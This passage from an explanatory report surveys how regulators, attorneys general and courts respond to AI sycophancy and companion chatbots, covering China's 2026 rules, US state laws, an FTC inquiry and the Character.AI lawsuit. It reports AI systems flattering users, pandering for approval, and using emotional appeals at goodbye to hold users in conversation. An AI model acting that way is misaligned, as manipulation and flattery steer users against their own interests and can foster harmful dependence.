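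China's rules for services that simulate a human personality and sustain an emotional relationship go further. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them in April 2026. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) explains that they bar providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence or damage real relationships, whatever the user's age. Translations differ on how broad this ban is. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) separates catering, dependence and damage to relationships with "or", which suggests that excessive catering is banned even when it causes neither of the other two.

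| Law | Status in October 2026 | Rules closest to pandering |
|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since November 5, 2025 | Reminders that the user is talking to an AI |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Break reminders for known minors |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since July 15, 2026 | No excessive catering or emotional manipulation, at any age |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No excessive praise or other manipulative engagement with minors |
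| Oregon, SB 1546 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No manipulative engagement with minors |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes another provision, which requires Chinese providers to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids them from continuing the conversation to hold the user back. If a goodbye counts as such a request, this would rule out the emotional appeals companion apps make when users say goodbye, including hints that the app has one more thing to say, which kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

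The highest fine is only about $30,000, which a service charging $20 a month would recover from 1,500 monthly payments. Regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores can remove it, which probably matters more to a large company. By the day the rules took effect, ByteDance had shut down the personas that users had built in Doubao (roughly 345 million monthly users), and Alibaba had done the same in Qwen (roughly 166 million).

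That response shows how a rule against dependence can hurt users. Just Security describes people mourning personas modeled on dead relatives after ten days' notice. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns, so some may have moved their attachment there. The required safety assessment doesn't score emotional dependence separately, so it's hard to tell whether the rule is reducing it.

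None of these laws would do much to protect the lunch entrepreneur. She is an adult, and China's rules exempt work assistants and question-and-answer services that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. Lawmakers have focused on children and emotional attachment, where the harm is most visible, and have left flattery about business plans and private quarrels mostly to the market.

### Regulators and courts

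Some officials argue that existing law covers sycophancy. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of U.S. states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports that the attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer people against their own interests, and warned that companies could be liable under state law. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), they asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings.

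The letter defines a sycophantic output as one in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. This definition is closer to pandering than to simple agreement, and it could be hard to prove from a conversation alone that an output meets it. But the letter is a warning and doesn't bind the courts.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots, particularly for children and teenagers. According to Just Security, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later.

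Private lawsuits have involved much more serious harm than bad advice. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, claiming that its design drew her 14-year-old son into compulsive use and contributed to his death. AlgeriaTech reports that the company and Google agreed to a mediated settlement in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family and make other companies more careful, but it doesn't establish whether a court would have found the design unlawful.

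Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, including the results of A/B tests that outsiders otherwise never see. Washington's and Oregon's laws will let individuals sue, and Orrick describes the damages as statutory, meaning the law sets the amount. This would help users who can show that a company broke the rules but can't put a dollar figure on the harm.

Users would find it hard to recover losses from ordinary bad advice through individual lawsuits. Suppose again that 50% of new businesses fail after candid advice and 60% fail after flattering advice. Candor would then have prevented only 10 of every 60 failures among the flattered entrepreneurs. One who sued could therefore show only a one-in-six chance that flattery caused her loss, while U.S. civil courts generally require her to show that it more likely than not did. An attorney general who sued over deceptive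 design could rely on the pattern across thousands of users, if the developer kept the records or had to produce them.
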